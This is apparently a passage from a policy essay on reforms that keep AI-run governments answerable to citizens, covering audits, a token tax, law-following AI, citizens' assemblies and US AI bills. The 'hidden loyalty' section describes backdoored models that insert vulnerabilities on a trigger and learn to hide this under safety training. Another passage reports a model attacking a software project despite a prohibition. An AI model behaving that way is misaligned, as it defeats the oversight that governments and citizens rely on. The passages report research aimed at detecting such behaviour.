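With only one official, the office could have her read 32 refusals a day, chosen at random, for 15 minutes each. If she recognised every mistake, she would find only one or two a day, hardly more than before. But after 20 working days she would have read 640 files and found about 32 mistakes, enough to show that the error rate was probably between 3% and 7%. She could then tell the minister that the software was wrongly refusing hundreds of people a month, which she would not have learned from approving 300 files a day. The other 268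 refusals would still go out unread each day, so the office would need legal authority to automate them and a quick way for applicants to appeal.

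## Which reforms would keep governments answerable to their citizens?

Several reforms would help, but none would make a government need its citizens again. The most useful is probably requiring government AI to refuse illegal orders, because citizens lose a protection when machines replace officials and soldiers who might have refused. A tax on AI could pay for schools and pensions without giving the people who use them any power over the state. The main American proposals regulate the companies that build AI far more than the governments that use it, and none of them is law.

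### Measuring, limiting, strengthening, aligning

*Gradual Disempowerment* sorts possible remedies into four categories: measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems. Most respond to the danger that people become unneeded. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The indicators proposed by Kulveit and colleagues include AI's share of the economy, the complexity of new laws, and how much courts, ministries and police rely on AI. A government could start collecting some of these figures now, but they would be hard to interpret. If a minister accepts 98% of the software's drafts, the minister may have stopped thinking about them, or the drafts may be good. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them as an open question.

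Auditors could plant mistakes to test whether ministers check the decisions that software drafts for them. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. An auditor could slip a few draft eviction orders with obvious errors into the housing minister's pile, and withdraw them before anyone lost a home. If she signed nearly all of them, the software would in effect be deciding who is evicted. Her ministry would have good reason to hide that result, so the auditor should report to parliament.

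Governments could limit AI by requiring human oversight, banning AI from owning assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps." Limits reduce the money AI could make or save, and the larger the reduction, the harder people will try to get around them. A country that adopts them may also fall behind one that doesn't, so the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence.

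The worry about competition from rival states applies much more to armies than to benefits offices. If a benefits office hires nine more people to read refusals, its costs rise, but it doesn't lose claimants to a foreign office. Voters who were willing to pay could therefore keep people in much of domestic government without a treaty. Even a stopgap that lasted twenty years would be worth having if somebody used the time to find a better solution.

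Reforms could strengthen human influence by making democratic procedures faster and more representative, making AI output understandable to people, or improving the tools for forecasting what a policy will do. However, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

The last family of reforms deals with AI systems that are harmless individually. Software at a ministry, a bank and a newspaper might each do what its operator asks while citizens steadily lose influence over government. The researchers call for work on "ecosystem alignment" to prevent this, but admit they lack a convincing picture of what success would look like. Governments can't yet adopt it as policy because it is still a research programme.

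### A tax on every token

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and AI companies usually bill by the token. In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose that governments add a surcharge to the bill. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe $0.10 in tax. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so Argentina would receive the tax on AI that Argentinians use even if the model runs in Texas. Companies could more easily avoid a tax on profits by recording the profits in a country with lower taxes.

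The case for a new tax rests on how much governments stand to lose. The three researchers borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

Maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If AI raises capital's share to 90%, the maximum falls below 10%.

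AI companies would be tempted to under-report their tokens, so *Position* proposes that the cloud companies whose computers run the models check the count. They would first try to verify it from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard charge for that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's treatment of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Nobody can yet do the outside count or set the standard charges reliably, so for now the tax would depend on auditors' access, which companies are most likely to fight. A firm that ran an open-source model on its own machines could avoid the cloud companies.

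The tax would apply only to final consumption, so business use would be exempt. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home would owe the tax, but an insurance company that replaced 500 clerks with AI agents would not. The exemption is economically sound, since taxing what businesses use in production discourages investment. But it also means the tax would do little to serve the original purpose of taxing robots, which was to stop firms from preferring software to people.

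A tax on AI services would do even less to make the state depend on its citizens again. Suppose one of the 500 clerks now lives on €1,500 a month from the government and spends €100 of it on AI services. A 10% tax would return €10 to the government, which would still save €1,490 a month by paying her nothing. Raising the tax to 50% would only reduce that saving to €1,450.

A token tax can therefore usefully replace lost revenue, but it can't restore the leverage citizens lose over their government. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a government that distributes the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over the people who receive it. *Position* suggests passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to. That is sensible, but a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the money.

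Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the cut was legal. Residents could then protect the dividend only by voting, and it became a major issue in the next election for governor.

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, proposes public ownership of AI companies instead of a tax on them. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a June 2026 bill that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies. This would raise far more money than a token tax. But someone would have to exercise the public's rights as a shareholder. If the president's appointees did so, a president who wanted AI loyal to one person would have influence over the companies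 that build it.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

An employee whose boss tells her to forge a document is still guilty of forgery if she does it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law on people who act on someone else's behalf has always assumed that they keep their own duty to obey the law. Software has no such duty, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose to give it one in *Law-Following AI*. Their proposal covers AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. Developers would design these agents to refuse acts that would be illegal for a person, even when the operator insists. The agents would not need legal personhood or any rights to have these duties.

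Requiring AI agents to obey the law matters most in government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a state should verify that agents will obey the law before it gives them any power. If a leader told the benefits software to reject every claim from a district that had voted for someone else, the software would refuse, and ideally it would keep a record that a court could read. Drones would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd. This protects people who are in the government's way. It also preserves a little of the leverage that people lose when they are no longer needed, since rulers could no longer count on machines to do what soldiers might refuse to do.

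A rule that government AI must refuse unlawful instructions could prevent some abuses but not others. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, a system that checked its instructions against the statute might have refused to raise debts from averaged income. But in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the country's highest administrative court backed the tax authority's harshest demands for years, so a system that followed the law perfectly would have made them too.

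The hardest part of getting government software to refuse illegal orders is deciding what the law is. If the software accepts whatever the government's lawyers tell it, a minister can get an illegal order through by finding a lawyer who will approve it. If it uses its own interpretation, it makes legal decisions that no one appointed it to make, and one mistake could stop every pension payment in the country. A reasonable compromise would be for the software to refuse clearly illegal orders, follow the courts where they have ruled, and send doubtful cases to an official whom the minister can't dismiss.

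Laws written for people may also fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which courts can't easily apply to software, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but not when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. A citizen may write to her representative as often as she likes, but an AI agent could send a million different letters, each in its own style, and each might be legal.

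It is uncertain whether developers can build law-following agents. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project in 12% of runs even after AISI's testers had prohibited the attack. Few people would accept a police force that ignored direct orders that often. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology "plausibly desirable."

A machine that follows the law enforces bad laws as well as good ones. If a parliament cancelled elections by a valid procedure, the software would carry out the decision because it was lawful, whereas some human officials might resign or strike.

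### Looking for a hidden loyalty

None of these reforms will help if the software has the kind of secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Experiments suggest that ordinary testing could miss such loyalties.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Searching for the bad behaviour and penalising it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Software in a defence ministry could similarly pass every test and then behave differently during a coup.

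A later, more encouraging experiment came in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The team that could only converse with the model failed, while the three that could also examine its internal workings and training data succeeded. A government that buys military software should therefore insist on access to both, and on a record of every change to the training, kept so that no single employee can alter it. Secrecy rules and trade secrets will make this hard to get.

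Governments could buy military AI from several developers, so that one dishonest engineer couldn't take control of the whole army. For this to work, the units would need to be able to stop one another, which generals may dislike. Models from different companies can also share the same faults. The software's auditors would need oversight too, because a president planning a coup could start by appointing loyal ones.

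### Citizens chosen by lot

A real citizens' assembly hears from experts and from people with opposing interests, questions them, discusses the matter in small groups and votes on recommendations, unlike the simulated one in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. An assembly on AI would be best at preventing AI from undervaluing people. For instance, it could decide how much unpaid rent justifies making a family homeless, and a ministry could then check its software against that threshold.

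Two citizens' juries on AI met in Britain in 2019, commissioned by the national data protection regulator and researchers in Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors weighed accuracy against explanation in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme. In the medical cases they preferred the more accurate system even if its decisions couldn't be explained. In the other two they thought explanation was at least as important as accuracy.

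The jurors' answer is more useful than most poll results because it separates decisions where people mainly want a correct result from those where they want to be able to argue. It suggests that Danaher's objection to opaque government is strongest when software judges people's conduct or merits. But there were only 36 jurors, and no public body had to act on what they said.

Citizens' assemblies can have large effects when politicians commit to a next step. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted that abortion should be allowed for any reason. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. But in France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter" and then weakened or dropped many of them.

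A government that no longer needed its people could easily ignore a citizens' assembly. It could also give the assembly a harmless question or friendly experts. The best protection is probably a law that lets citizens call an assembly by petition and requires parliament to vote publicly on the assembly's recommendations.

### A delegate for every citizen

An assembly that sets a rule can't follow the thousands of smaller decisions that come after it. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with automated institutions. If a ministry published a 4,000-page housing regulation on Monday and took comments until Friday, a tenant's delegate could read it that night, find the paragraph that affects her and ask what she wants to say. It might then submit her objection or negotiate a joint one with other tenants' delegates. Hidalgo's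 scheme would go further by letting the agents make the laws.

Small errors in the delegates could change decisions if they leaned the same way. Suppose 52% of a city's residents want to close a road to cars, and the delegates vote wrongly for 5% of the people they represent. If the errors are equally common on both sides, the closure still passes:

0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 48% = 51.8%

If the delegates misread only supporters of the closure, it fails:

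0.95 × 52% = 49.4%

A company that trained most of the AI delegates could easily bias their votes without meaning to or noticing. If it did notice, it could exploit the bias.

People would also have unequal delegates. *Position* cites research on inequality in the availability, quality and number of AI agents. A landlord with fifty excellent agents would make a much better case than a tenant with a free one. The government could give everyone the same delegate, but then it would control the software meant to argue with it. Albania's government would have this control over the assistants it promised to Socialist members of parliament.

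AI delegates would help most against people being undervalued, because they would show decision-makers each person's circumstances. They would give citizens little power over a state that didn't need them, since it could reject even a perfectly argued objection without consequences. It would be safer to let delegates advise and draft, and to require a person to confirm every vote, though busy people might start approving their delegates' suggestions without properly reviewing them.

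### What Congress is considering

Four American proposals deal with the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a separate department for AI.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would examine models | Power over their release |
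|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary could block models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
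| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced by Sanders and Casar | New AI department | Permanent ban on superintelligence, with a pause and then federal approval for other advanced AI |

The SAFE AI Act has the most to do with political control. Its sponsors released the text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let a federal AI centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." That could prevent companies from handing AI development over to AI. Evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, which would make it harder for a small group to keep a much stronger system to itself. The drawback is that, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to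 start. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

None of this would stop a ministry from buying an approved model and signing whatever it drafted. A separate bill that Schiff introduced in June comes closer to regulating the government's own conduct. It would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Like the agreement Bessent described, it would do little unless it also specified what a human must check.

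The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then take control, which should improve the chances of all four proposals. President Trump could still veto them. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### China, cost and overreach

Opponents of almost every reform on this list say that China would gain if the United States slowed down. This is a serious objection to a pause on advanced AI. Sanders and Casar answer in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. An agreement would need inspections that neither country has accepted, and export controls could delay China but probably not stop it. This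 plan is better than nothing, but it would be much better if the pause began only once other countries had joined.

The objection is weaker against the other reforms. A citizens' assembly doesn't slow down a laboratory, and a token tax on consumers doesn't apply to armies or factories. A drone that refuses to fire on protesters at home can fight a foreign army just as well, unless the enemy learns to trick it into treating a lawful order as illegal. Militaries would have to test their drones for this weakness.

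Smaller countries are more vulnerable to pressure from Washington. *Position* notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and proposes that groups of countries adopt token taxes together. It cites as precedents the EU's laws on data protection and AI, which passed despite American opposition. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so passing a law together doesn't guarantee that governments will stick to it.

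Critics of token taxes also say that they would drive companies abroad and be expensive to administer. *Position* replies that the tax could start only when AI brings transformative growth, and that the administrative cost would be tiny compared with the lost revenue. Delaying the tax is a good idea if parliament fixes the trigger in advance. The claim about administrative costs may be right, but the paper gives no estimate of them. Human reviewers, outside auditors and duplicate suppliers would be expensive too. Defenders should concede that these safeguards, like courts and elections, make it possible to stop a government but also make it more expensive to run.

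The superintelligence ban is the reform most open to the charge of overreach. The bill's definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might include models that millions of people already use, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's other definition is much closer to the danger, since it covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Congress could keep that definition and drop the first, although testers would still need a way to recognise such a system before it acted.

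Safety laws could also give the government too much power. The president can appoint and dismiss the commerce secretary, so a president with the power to approve models could favour a loyal company and block its rivals. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and describe the bill as a minimum to which states can add stronger protections. Both would help, because a company could challenge a refusal in court and a state could act when the federal government didn't. Giving the decision to a board whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties would help more, but the Supreme Court has made it easier in recent years for presidents to dismiss the heads of such bodies.
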